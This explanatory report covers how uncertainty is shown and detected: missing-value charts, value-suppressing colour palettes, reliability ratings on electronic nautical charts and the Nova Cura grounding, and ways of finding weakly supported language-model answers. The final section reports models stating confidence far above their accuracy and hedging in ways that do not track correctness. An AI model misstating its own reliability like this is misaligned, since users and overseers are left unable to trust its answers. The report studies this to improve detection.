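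Trend lines were harder for readers than averages. No version consistently reduced bias. The animation made answers more consistent, and it probably reduced bias when half the points were incomplete, but not when 30% were. Static bars, curves and bands mostly made answers worse. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people struggle to combine so many uncertainties. A trend line depends on both coordinates, so readers had to consider 15 or 25 uncertain points at once, about twice as many as when they estimated an average.

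In the averaging task, people who saw no estimates were more confident than those who saw hollow circles. The researchers had expected them to be less confident, since they knew that data were missing. The model's estimated chance that an average participant would rate their confidence at 3 or more out of 5 was 64% with no estimates, 52% with hollow circles and 31% with confidence intervals. Sarma and colleagues argue that such a drop in confidence can be useful, because it may stop people from drawing strong but wrong conclusions. The group with the least biased answers was also the least confident, so choosing the chart with the most confident readers would have meant choosing the wrong one. Across the experiment, confidence was only weakly related to error on averages and unrelated to error on trends.

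### Choosing with incomplete figures

In *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration*, Song, Fu and colleagues (2021) studied people making a decision of their own rather than answering set questions. Eighteen graduate students each built an imaginary portfolio from 81 real companies with their names removed. They used an interactive scatterplot that could show any two of the companies' figures, such as earnings per share and the change in price over a year. The researchers had deleted some of the figures.

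Nine students saw a plot that left out any company lacking one of the two figures, with a line of text giving the number of companies left out. The other nine saw a plot that showed these companies at estimated positions with error bars. Each estimate was the average for the three most similar companies.

Of the nine students who had only the count, six said they had trouble working out which companies or figures were missing, and all had difficulty comparing companies. Many dropped their original plan and started again with different criteria. The students who saw estimates mostly kept to their plans. They checked whether an estimate followed the general trend and decided whether to believe it. They also spoke more confidently about their final choices. One said that including a company with a missing figure had at least been "a conscious decision on my part".

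These readers acted on a sign, but it is less clear that they acted well. Checking an estimate against the general trend is a weak test, because the estimate is an average of the three most similar companies, which are themselves part of the trend. It will usually fall close to the trend whether or not the true figure does. Four students also asked for the error bars to show a 95% confidence interval. The bars showed a standard deviation, but the tool did not explain this, so some students were using a range without knowing what it meant.

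Song and colleagues did not measure whether the students chose well. They had deleted the figures themselves, so they could have partly tested this by checking whether each chosen company actually met the student's criteria. The estimates did not reliably change how demanding or frustrating the students found the task, but with nine people in each group, only a large difference would have shown up.

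### Colours that merge as doubt grows

A reader who sees an error bar has to remember what it means and decide how much to discount the estimate. In *Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes*, Correll, Moritz and Heer (2018) designed colour scales that reduce this effort by removing colour differences that the data cannot support.

An ordinary map of two variables gives every combination its own colour. With eight classes of asthma rate and four levels of certainty, that makes 32 colours, many of them hard to tell apart. A value-suppressing palette has many colours for certain data and few for uncertain data. *Variance suppressing uncertainty palette*, software that implements this idea, doubles the number of classes with each step up in certainty. Four levels have 1, 2, 4 and 8 classes, from least to most certain, or 15 colours in total. The software also makes the colours paler and greyer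 as certainty falls.

To choose a county's colour, the software expresses its rate as a fraction v of the full scale and calculates

class = 1 + ⌊v × 2^(j−1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. (A rate at the very top of the scale goes into the highest class.) Suppose the scale runs from 0% to 16%, and two counties have rates of 9% and 13%, so that v is 0.5625 and 0.8125.

| Certainty | Number of colours | Class containing the 9% county | Class containing the 13% county |
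|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4, most certain | 8 | 8–10% | 12–14% |
| Level 3 | 4 | 8–12% | 12–16% |
| Level 2 | 2 | 8–16% | 8–16% |
| Level 1, least certain | 1 | 0–16% | 0–16% |

At levels 1 and 2 the counties have the same colour, so a reader who has forgotten what the pale colours mean still cannot rank one above the other. With a separate sign such as hatching, the reader could see the two shades of blue and ignore the hatching.

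In an online experiment, Correll and colleagues found that people gave more weight to uncertainty in decision tasks with these palettes than with ordinary two-variable maps. This is one of the clearer results on whether people act on a sign, rather than just notice or like it. The extra weight is an improvement only if people had been giving uncertainty too little, which seems likely in general, given how little people allowed for the missing causes in the fault trees. But a palette can also hide a real difference. If the second county truly has the higher rate, a health department that sees one colour may divide its money equally between the two.

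The design works only where colour shows the value. Sarma and colleagues could not use it because their scatterplots showed values by position. A county with no figures at all still needs its own colour, or readers could mistake it for a county at level 1, where somebody has made at least a rough measurement.

### Decisions and preferences

Only a small part of the research on uncertainty maps tests how they affect decisions. Kinkeldey, MacEachren and Schiewe (2014), in *How to assess visual communication of uncertainty?*, reviewed the user studies and found that most work in the field develops new ways to draw uncertainty, while little of it tests them. A second review, *Evaluating the effect of visually represented geodata uncertainty on decision-making* (Kinkeldey, MacEachren and colleagues, 2017), looked at effects on decisions and also noted that evaluation had received less attention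 than the development of new methods. Researchers had long assumed that showing uncertainty would help people decide, and many did not test that assumption.

Some of the studies that did check found a benefit. Leitner and Buttenfield (2000), whose experiment Edwards and Nelson summarise, found that adding information about certainty to a map could increase the number of correct answers in a decision task. Other studies found no benefit. Eaton and colleagues (2005), whose study Song and Szafir describe, compared zeros, open gaps and special symbols for missing values in line graphs. They found no significant differences between the methods, and people interpreted the graphs confidently even when critical data were missing.

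A change in people's decisions is not necessarily an improvement. *Evaluating implicit visualization of uncertainty for public policy decision support* (Deitrick, 2012) asked 30 people, mainly specialists in geographic data and planning, to rank three water policies by how well they would protect groundwater in an uncertain climate. They ranked the same policies three times, using a map without uncertainty, a map that showed uncertainty as transparency, and a chart of outcomes for many possible river flows. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 4 (complete reversal), the rankings changed by an average of 1.20 between the two maps and 2.27 between the transparency map and the chart. Deitrick concluded that how uncertainty was shown influenced people's choices.

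The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The score cannot fall below zero, so inconsistent ranking alone would raise its average above zero. Someone who ranked the policies at random each time would average 2.67. The study did not measure how much rankings change when people see the same map twice. In five of six comparisons, participants who said they had not used the graphic changed their rankings more than those who said they had. Deitrick acknowledged that other factors might have contributed. There was also no correct ranking, so even a real influence might have made the decisions worse.

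When researchers have no correct answer to score against, they often ask people which design they prefer or find most logical, but these ratings can mislead. Eaton's participants preferred graphs that marked missing values explicitly, although the marks did not reliably improve their accuracy. Andreasson and Riveiro (2014), also described by Song and Szafir, found that people making decisions strongly disliked fuzziness, one of the properties that MacEachren's participants had rated most logical.

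The design that readers rate as logical can be the opposite of the one that improves their answers. MacEachren's participants found it logical for lighter symbols to mean less certain data, and not the reverse. In Leitner and Buttenfield's experiment, adding information about certainty increased the number of correct answers when lighter shades meant more certain data. The two experiments used different maps and tasks, so the second does not show that MacEachren's participants were wrong. But a designer who followed the ratings alone could choose the shading that Leitner and Buttenfield advised against.

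## Why did navigators ignore the reliability ratings on electronic charts?

Electronic nautical charts carry a rating of how reliable the depths are in each area, but navigators often have to open a menu to see it. In a 2011 survey by the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which sets the standards for these charts, most of the mariners who used electronic charts said they did not use the ratings. Researchers who test uncertainty symbols, by contrast, usually show readers the symbol directly.

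### What the letters promise

National hydrographic offices divide each electronic chart into areas and give every area a zone-of-confidence rating. The table uses the definitions in the IHO's *Summary Report on a Survey by the Data Quality Working Group* (2012) and shows the permitted error calculated for a charted depth of 30 metres.

| Rating | Position correct to within | Depth correct to within | At 30 m | Search of the seafloor |
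|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 m + 5% of depth | 0.5 m + 1% of depth | 0.8 m | Full; surveyors detected and measured significant features |
| A2 | 20 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | 1.6 m | Full, as for A1 |
| B | 50 m | 1 m + 2% of depth | 1.6 m | Not full; uncharted hazards are not expected but may exist |
| C | 500 m | 2 m + 5% of depth | 3.5 m | Not full; depths may differ from the chart |
| D | Worse than C | Worse than C | Worse than C | Not full; depths may differ greatly from the chart |
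| U | Unassessed | Unassessed | Unassessed | Unassessed |

Each rating combines position accuracy, depth accuracy and seafloor coverage, and a navigator may care about only one of them. A2 and B specify the same depth accuracy, but in a B area nobody has searched the whole seafloor, so a ship is more likely to hit an uncharted rock there.

The rating U is easy to confuse with D, or with an unsurveyed area. D means the hydrographic office assessed the data and found them poor, or found too little information to judge them. U means the office has not yet assessed the data. In both cases, the chart still shows depths that somebody measured at some time.

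Even a navigator who reads the rating can be misled. An earlier study cited by the IHO found that hydrographic offices differ considerably in how they rate old surveys, so two areas with the same rating may not be equally reliable. Ratings also go out of date. Hydro International's *Safe Navigation with Uncertain Hydrographic Data* describes how the Goodwin Sands, a shifting bank off the coast of Kent, moved 1,500 metres in the 12 years between two surveys. The chart had an A1 rating because the latest survey, from 2009, was excellent. A few years later, the sands were probably several hundred metres from their charted position, but the rating still indicated an accuracy of about five metres.

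On screen, the ratings appear as an optional layer of small star symbols repeated across the chart. Better surveys get more stars (a B rating gets four), and unassessed areas get the letter U. The stars are therefore most crowded where navigators need the least caution. Some paper charts show the same ratings in a small diagram of the zones.

### The same ratings on paper and on screen

The IHO distributed its questionnaire through its member states and analysed 574 of the more than 600 responses. Of those 574, 421 came from people with over ten years' experience of navigation. Of 193 users of electronic charts, 149 (77%) did not use the ratings, whereas 82 (75%) of the 109 people whose paper charts had the diagram of ratings did use it. The IHO concluded that mariners disliked the digital version of the ratings, since most were willing to use them on paper.

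The comparison is somewhat biased against electronic charts because it counted people who had never noticed the ratings as non-users. For paper charts, it left out people who had never noticed the diagram, since only those who said their charts had one went on to say whether they used it.

Another result suggests that this does not explain the whole gap. Many paper charts have a source diagram, a small map showing who surveyed each area and when. Of the 405 people who said their charts had one, 296 (73%) used it. Even if every other respondent had such a chart and overlooked the diagram, those 296 would be 52% of all 574 respondents, more than double the 23% who used the on-screen ratings. This is only a rough check, because source diagrams give survey dates instead of ratings.

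The survey results suggest the opposite of Edwards and Nelson's experiment, where changed symbols worked better than a small extra map. The results probably differ because the experiment's symbols were always visible. On the ships, the printed diagram was always on the sheet, but the stars over the depths appeared only when navigators turned them on.

The IHO also asked mariners whether they understood various signs, and asked those who said yes to explain them. The last two rows of this table cover codes from electronic charts.

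| Sign | Said they understood it | Of those, explained it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsurveyed" | 88% | 94% |
| "Rep'd (1999)", for something reported in 1999 but not confirmed | 62% | 36% |
| A depth in upright figures, for a less reliable sounding | 44% | 36% |
| SUREND, the end date of the survey | 21% | 94% |
| HORACC, horizontal accuracy | 24% | 57% |

The plain note "Unsurveyed" scored about 88%, an approximate figure because one question covered both this note and another. Many people thought that upright figures meant a different unit of measurement. The score for "Rep'd (1999)" was low partly because answers were marked wrong if they did not say that the report was unconfirmed. A mariner could fail that test and still steer well clear. The published results do not include a similar test of the stars, so they do not show how many mariners could read them.

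All of these figures come from volunteers, who probably care more about data quality than other mariners do, so actual use of the ratings may have been even lower. The answers were also self-reported, and nobody observed the mariners at work. The IHO acknowledged that marking the explanations was subjective and that someone else might have arrived at slightly different percentages.

### 112 metres of water on the screen

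The survey took place before July 2012, when international rules began to require electronic chart displays on large ships. An accident four years later suggests that the ratings were still easy to miss.

On 20 April 2016 the Dutch freighter Nova Cura was sailing through the strait between Lesbos and Turkey at operating speed when it ran onto Lamnas Reef and became a total loss. The ship needed 5.8 metres of water, and its electronic chart showed 112 metres at that spot.

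In *Digital navigation* (2017), the Dutch Safety Board traced the error to a survey from 1967. The Greek navy's hydrographic service had four survey vessels and gave priority to the major ports. In 2004, it made an electronic chart from its old paper one without surveying the strait again. Both charts showed the reef about 400 metres too far north. A British paper chart made using satellite images showed shallow water where the ship struck.

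The electronic chart had a U rating for this area. The layer that displays the ratings is off by default, and neither the captain nor the second mate, who had planned the voyage, knew what the rating was. The Dutch Safety Board attributed this to their being unfamiliar with the concept of the ratings. Its report does not record whether the layer was on that morning, but a crew who did not know about the ratings had little reason to switch it on.

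The officers had thought about the reef. They had planned to sail west of Lesbos to Izmir, but their destination changed to Aliaga on the way. The captain chose a route north of the island that saved two hours, without repeating the full planning process. On the morning of the accident, the first mate noticed that a turning point was close to the charted shallows. The captain moved it from 415 metres away to between 500 and 600 metres, which might have been enough if the reef had been where the chart showed it.

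Even if they had seen the U, they would not have known how far away to stay. A position error of 400 metres is within the limit for a C rating, and a U sets no limit. The depth limits would not have helped either. A C rating allows an error of 7.6 metres at a charted depth of 112 metres, which would seem harmless to the crew of a ship that needs less than six metres of water. A navigator who understood the U would have had good reason to keep much further away or look for other evidence, but would have had to choose the distance without guidance from the rating.

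The crew had other warnings of the reef. Two lighthouses on Lesbos had coloured sectors that overlapped over it, and the sailing directions for the area described the danger. On the screen, the shallow area stopped abruptly at the border between the Greek and Turkish charts, which should have looked odd. The captain saw the lights but thought one marked a different shoal. Because the crew missed or misread several warnings, the accident does not prove that displaying the rating would have saved the ship.

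### Why the layer stayed off

The most obvious explanation is the default setting, which hides the ratings behind a menu. This fits both the accident and the difference between paper and screen, because a printed diagram needs no menu. But the printed diagram also uses clear boundaries instead of stars and does not obscure the depths, so the survey cannot separate the effect of hiding the ratings from the effects of the symbols and the clutter. An experiment in a ship simulator could separate them by showing some crews the stars from the start, leaving others to find the menu, and recording how close to doubtful shoals each group planned to sail.

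Unclear symbols may well discourage people from using the ratings, since they have to learn that more stars mean better data. But this doesn't explain the Nova Cura case well, because the ship's chart would have displayed a U rather than stars.

Clutter helps to explain why navigators leave the layer off even when they know about it. The Dutch Safety Board compared the same chart with and without the symbols and found that they cluttered the chart if left on. It advised navigators to turn the layer on briefly while planning a voyage and check the ratings along the whole route. This works only if they check again when they change the route at sea, which the Board also recommended but the Nova Cura's captain did not do. Keeping the layer on permanently would mean navigators didn't have to remember to turn it on, but the symbols would always obscure the depths.

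Many mariners blame a lack of training. In the IHO's survey, 183 people (66% of those who answered) said they had received too little training on data quality, and 216 (78%) wanted more. Yet the share who did not use the ratings varied little with experience. The Nova Cura's officers had taken a course on electronic chart displays, and its captain had 26 years at sea. Experience and general courses evidently do not guarantee that people learn about the ratings. A course specifically on the ratings might still work.

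Some mariners trust the chart. When the IHO asked people why they did not use the diagrams on paper charts, the most common reason they chose was that they had sailed the same route many times. Among those who wrote their own answer, the most common was "I trust that the charts are correct". The same level of trust cannot fully explain why navigators ignore the ratings on screen, because about three quarters of the people asked did use the paper diagrams. However, the Dutch Safety Board thought trust might be stronger on screen. A modern display can give the impression that its data are just as modern. It also lets navigators zoom in closely and shows the ship's position very precisely, even when the surrounding chart comes from an old survey.

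Navigators probably ignored the ratings mainly because the ratings were hidden and navigators were not taught about them. These two problems reinforce each other, because people who have never heard of the ratings will not look for them in a menu, and they will not come across them by chance when the layer is off by default.

### Lines and dots to count

Mariners in the 2011 survey favoured a colour overlay they could switch on when needed. According to the IHO's *Conditional visualization methodology of Quality of Bathymetric Data* (2019), a long-held plan for a red, amber and green wash was later abandoned as a result of work on the display. A wash can hide or change the blues that charts use for depth.

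Christos Kastrisios and Colin Ware, of the University of New Hampshire, tried textures that leave most of the chart visible. They designed them for a planned replacement for the ratings, which runs from 1 for the best data to 5 for the worst and keeps U for unassessed. The UNH Center for Coastal and Ocean Mapping's *Data Quality Indicators for bathymetric data on ECDIS display* lists five requirements. The display should

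- interfere as little as possible with the rest of the chart;
- show unambiguously which category applies;
- emphasise the areas with more uncertainty;
- be easy to remember;
- work in every display mode, including the darker ones for dusk and night.

One design used lines and the other used clusters of dots. Navigators count the lines or dots to read the rating, with one for level 1, two for level 2 and so on. U has its own texture. More marks mean worse data, unlike the stars, where more mean better data. The researchers compared these two designs with three others, which used opaque colours, transparent colours, and a mixture of colours and textures.

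An online survey drew 94 responses from professionals who work with charts, 86 of them with experience at sea. Respondents ranked lines first and dots second, and the two designs together received 70.9% of first places in the bright daytime mode and 60.5% in the dusk mode. Lines were also the only design with an average score above the midpoint of the scale on all five requirements. Respondents found the dots easy to remember but less effective at emphasising doubtful areas.

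The researchers then gave 26 students a reading test in the laboratory. The students saw randomly generated charts and had to identify the rating under a crosshair, at first with a legend and later from memory. With the dots, they were fastest in both conditions and made the fewest errors. Lines, the professionals' favourite design, were slower to read than dots but still did well. Transparent colours produced the slowest answers and very high error rates.

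Countable marks are also easier to read when only part of the scale is on screen. Kastrisios and Ware (2022), in *Subjective and Objective Evaluation of Data Quality Visualization Methods on Navigational Charts*, included one survey question with a correct answer, about a chart that showed a single category. The colour designs led to far more errors on this question than in the laboratory. Three dots mean level 3 on any chart, but it is hard to tell which level orange stands for without seeing the other colours. This matters on a ship because zooming in often leaves only one rating in view.

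Neither test included the stars that charts use now, so the results don't show how much either texture would improve on them. The students also only had to name a rating, not notice it while busy with other work or decide how far to stay from a reef. The designs would not help a navigator who never turns the layer on.

### What the new chart standard will show

The IHO is replacing S-57, the current standard for electronic charts, with S-101. The IHO's data quality working group at first decided to drop the letter ratings from the new standard. Hydro International reported that the chart would instead store the elements of quality separately, and the ship's display would combine them into one indicator, perhaps taking account of the tide and the ship's draught. By 2019 the group had also rejected the stars.

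The letters and star symbols then returned as temporary measures. The IHO's *Modelling of Quality of Bathymetric Data* (2021) proposed keeping the letters during the transition to give hydrographic offices more time to supply the new details. The IHO's *Portrayal subWG summary report* (2021) recommended keeping the star symbols too while displays must handle both kinds of chart. It also called for tests with mariners and a campaign to educate them about any new display, starting at least a year before the old standard ends.

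A draft in the IHO's *Options for Modelling of Quality of Bathymetric Data and Spatial Quality* (2023) still included the letters. It also had a category for assessed areas of open ocean deeper than 200 metres, where the display would show no quality symbols. Omitting the symbols would reduce clutter where ships have plenty of water beneath them, but a navigator would need to know that a blank there means the data have been assessed.

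According to the IHO's *ENC & ECDIS* page, Edition 2.0.0 of S-101 came into force on 1 January 2026. Spatial Source's *Global S-100 framework implementation begins* (2026) reported in April that the first group of new standards was ready for operational use. There is less agreement on how the new displays should show errors in depth. In November 2025 the IHO (2025) announced the adoption of a specification for these displays, S-98 Edition 2.0.0. Australia voted in favour but objected that the specification's method covered only horizontal accuracy. It wanted manufacturers to label the control "H Accuracy" so that mariners would not assume it also covered depth.

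The IHO replied that its working groups were still discussing the matter and that the next edition would contain more guidance. Two months earlier, a meeting in Busan had agreed to consider developing the use of both kinds of accuracy, starting with advice on how offices should encode them (IHO, *Combined 10th Meeting of ENC Working Group*, 2025). The IHO has not yet announced a date for the next edition, 3.0.0.

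Horizontal accuracy is at least the kind that mattered off Lesbos. But under the 2023 draft, an office that has not assessed an area must leave the figures for both kinds of accuracy empty. If that rule applies, the new display would have no figure to use for a chart rated U, like the Nova Cura's.

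## How can a system tell where a language model's support is thin?

A hydrographic office can rate a chart because it has records of who surveyed each area and when. A language model has no such records for its sentences, so a system must find the poorly supported ones some other way before it can warn readers about them. Scientists who make maps with machine learning have a similar problem, and one of their methods checks every prediction against the data behind it.

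### Masking unfamiliar places

Soil scientists and ecologists often sample a limited number of sites, then train a model to estimate values everywhere else from variables such as temperature and rainfall. The resulting map has no gaps. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) give the example of a world map of nematodes, tiny soil worms, that covers central Africa and north-east Asia although none of the samples came from there. Map-makers often leave out Antarctica because the model plainly does not apply there, but other environments unlike the sampled ones are harder to recognise.

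Meyer and Pebesma find them with a dissimilarity index:

index = distance to the nearest training point ÷ mean distance between training points

These distances measure differences in conditions, not kilometres. The distance between two valleys on different continents is zero if the model's variables have the same values in both. Suppose a model uses one variable, and its three training sites have values of 1, 2 and 4. The distances between pairs of sites are 1, 2 and 3, so the mean is 2. A new place with a value of 9 is 5 away from the nearest site, so it scores 5/2 = 2.5.

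With several variables, the method first puts them on a common scale by subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then multiplies each one by its importance in the model. Suppose a place differs from a training site by one standard deviation in rainfall, which has a weight of 4, and by two in slope, which has a weight of 1. The weighted differences are 4 and 2, and the distance is √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5. Rainfall contributes most of the distance, although the two places differ more in slope.

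The cut-off comes from cross-validation, a standard way to estimate a model's error. The map-maker splits the training data into parts, then tests the model on each part after training it on the others. Each training point gets an index based on its nearest neighbour outside its own part, and the cut-off is the highest index, ignoring outliers. If each of the three sites is its own part, the sites at 1 and 2 score 0.5 and the site at 4 scores 1, so the cut-off is 1. The map would show predictions for values from −1 to 6 and mask the new place at 9.

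Meyer and Pebesma call the unmasked part the area of applicability. The cross-validation error should hold there on average. In a preprint of the same paper, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the training values. In 972 simulated prediction tasks, the error inside that area was on average almost the same as the cross-validation error, and the error outside it was considerably higher.

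The index does not distinguish a place with one similar training site from a place with ten. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, therefore count the training points within the cut-off for each place. They tested this on a simulated variable across Europe with known true values. With 100 randomly placed samples, the typical error was 0.10 over the whole map and 0.044 inside the area of applicability. Predictions also tended to be better where more training points fell within the cut-off.

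A more common check is to train many models and measure how much their predictions differ. Meyer and Pebesma show that this can fail where training data are lacking. In their example, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) made very unreliable predictions beyond the range of its training data, but the trees disagreed no more than they did within that range, so their agreement showed only that the prediction was stable.

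Developers cannot easily define an area of applicability for a chatbot, because a question can't be described by a short list of variables such as rainfall and slope, and few companies publish their training text. Most methods for text therefore examine the model's output or internal activity, which gives evidence about the model's uncertainty and only indirectly about its training text.

### Unsure, unsupported and wrong

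A model is unsure when it gives substantial probability to several different answers. Being unsure, having thin support and being wrong are three different things.

| Case | Unsure? | Thin support? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document gives the year, and the model picks one of forty likely years | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| One careless website gives a wrong year, and the model always repeats it | No | Yes | Yes |
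| Two good histories count the opening differently, and the model picks the accepted year | Yes | No | No |
| Many good documents give the year, but the model confidently writes another | No | No | Yes |

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found many examples of the last case. Between 10% and 40% of wrong answers to questions that a model could otherwise answer correctly passed the threshold for high certainty. *HACK* (2025) separates these errors from confident errors by a model that never had the right information. More documents might fix errors caused by missing information, but not those a model makes when it already has the information.

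Tests of detection methods usually measure how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because correctness is easier to grade than the amount of support. A common measure, AUROC, can be called a separation score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two right answers score 90 and 60, and two wrong ones score 70 and 50. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the separation score is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

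Separating right answers from wrong ones is different from being well calibrated. A system that gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would separate them perfectly, but it would be badly calibrated if half its answers were wrong.

### How probable were the words?

The cheapest method uses probabilities that the model has already calculated. The system takes the logarithm of each token's probability and averages them:

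average = (1/T) × Σ log p(w_t)

Here T is the number of tokens and p(w_t) is the probability of token t. Suppose a model writes "The bridge opened in 1887" as five tokens, with a probability of 0.95 for each of the first four and 0.03 for the year. The average log-probability is about −0.74, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.48 per token. Averaging over the easy words hides most of the doubt about the year, and would hide more in a longer sentence.

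Measuring a model's confidence at the right token helps show where its support is thin. *The First Token Knows* (2026) compared methods on short factual questions using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Confidence at the first token of an answer had an average separation score of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning between repeated answers and 0.700 for the model's stated confidence. First-token confidence probably suits these questions because the answer starts almost at once. In a paragraph, the doubtful claim may come much later.

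Larger models give mixed results. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) tested a measure based on average token probability with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The measure scored 0.71, 0.72 and 0.81 on three sets of factual questions.

Token probability partly reflects how difficult the question is. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested four measures of token certainty in 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure. In every combination, certainty was better at comparing different questions than at telling right from wrong answers to the same question, and the difference was statistically clear in 34. A low score may therefore be a reasonable warning that the question is hard, but a weaker guide to whether a particular answer is wrong.

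The measure can also mislead when a model honestly admits that it doesn't know. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions writes "I don't know" with high probability, so the refusal scores the same as a confident correct answer. For questions about citations, wrong answers even tended to score as more confident than correct ones.

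Some companies do not release token probabilities. A developer can instead run the finished answer through a separate open model and use that model's probabilities. But *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that these measure the open model's uncertainty about the text, and the two models may have learned different things.

### Do repeated answers agree?

Token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that name Paris as the capital of France, but split it between "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that compares meanings instead. The system runs the same question through the model ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups answers that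 imply each other. In the version described by *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), two answers go into the same group only if a separate language model puts the probability that each implies the other above 50%.

The system then calculates the entropy of the groups, where p_c is the share of answers in group c:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Suppose five of ten answers give 1887 as the year the footbridge opened, three give 1891 and two give 1902. Then H = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2), which is about 1.03 with natural logarithms. H would be 0 if all ten gave the same year, however they phrased it, and about 2.30 if each gave a different year.

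Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models. Semantic entropy had a separation score of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. They also adapted the method to biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether new answers agreed with the claim.

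The grouping can separate answers that don't conflict. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered 1998 once and 1 October 1998 twice. The system treated these as different answers and reported doubt.

Scores on newer models are often lower. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) reports semantic entropy scores between 0.61 and 0.75 on four question sets answered by GPT-4.1. Tao and colleagues found that, for gpt-oss-120b, a measure of agreement in meaning did better than token probability on one question set and worse on the other two.

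The bigger problem is that a model can repeat the same mistake. Suppose a model has learned from many web pages the false claim that goldfish forget everything within seconds. It may give that answer ten times out of ten, with an entropy of 0. Its support is thin because little of the plentiful text on the subject is reliable. Asking again will not reveal this because, as with the random forest, agreement shows only that the answer is stable.

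Farquhar and colleagues said from the start that their method does not help with systematic errors of this kind. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy than right ones, but the separation score was only 0.58. The method can also fail on ordinary trivia. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found that many of Qwen3 4B's answers to trivia questions had near-zero entropy, and that these included both right and wrong answers.

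### Asking the model for a number

A system can also prompt the model to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. This works with any chatbot, takes only one reply, and produces a confidence score that people can read. But the score is also generated text, so it may not reflect how much support the answer has.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's estimates of its chances of success were far too high but still useful. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. The model then tried to resolve them. After the researchers removed unclear problems and ones that someone had already solved, 87 remained.

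| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's own estimates implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved 9. Solving 9 open conjectures is remarkable, but the forecast was very poor. The model was much better at ranking the problems, with a separation score of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. The test covers only problems the model expected to solve, and forecasting success is harder than judging a finished answer.

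The best models look better on multiple-choice questions. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 questions to 15 models and calculated their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and always said 25% would score about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser would, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worst at 0.367.

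Some of the questions come unusually close to testing for thin support. One was about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026, which nobody could work out without having seen the kiosk. On questions like this, models tended to state a confidence of about 25%, which is right for a guess. But when asked for a specific word from a well-known book, some models were badly overconfident. A model may have been trained on a lot of text about the book and still be unable to reproduce the fifth word of chapter seven, whereas an obscure kiosk is easier to recognise as unknown.

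Other tests found similar differences between models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while some other models were usually off by 70 to 90 percentage points. On a chart-reading quiz in Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 84%, which is about five times as many wrong answers.

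### Do hedges follow a model's confidence?

Most people never ask a chatbot for a percentage, but they see hedges such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". To compare hedges with numbers, Tao and colleagues collected human ratings of how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, and trained a small model to predict these ratings. They tested chatbots on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The table gives separation scores, counting a refusal to answer as zero confidence.

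| Model | Hedges, normal question | Hedges, told to hedge if unsure | Stated number | Agreement in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | Not reported |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | Not reported |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

With a normal question, the hedges of GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick were no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5's stated confidence numbers did separate them, so the model had useful information that its wording didn't show. Claude Sonnet 4's numbers were useless, but its hedges worked well once the instructions asked for them. A developer would therefore have to test each model, because the best method for one can be the worst for another.

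Training can improve a model's hedges without a special instruction. Tao and colleagues measured agreement among ten answers from Qwen3-8B, matched each level of agreement with suitably hedged sentences, and trained the model on those sentences. The separation score of its hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one question set, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA. Because the training target was agreement, this method would also teach a model to sound sure of mistakes it makes consistently.

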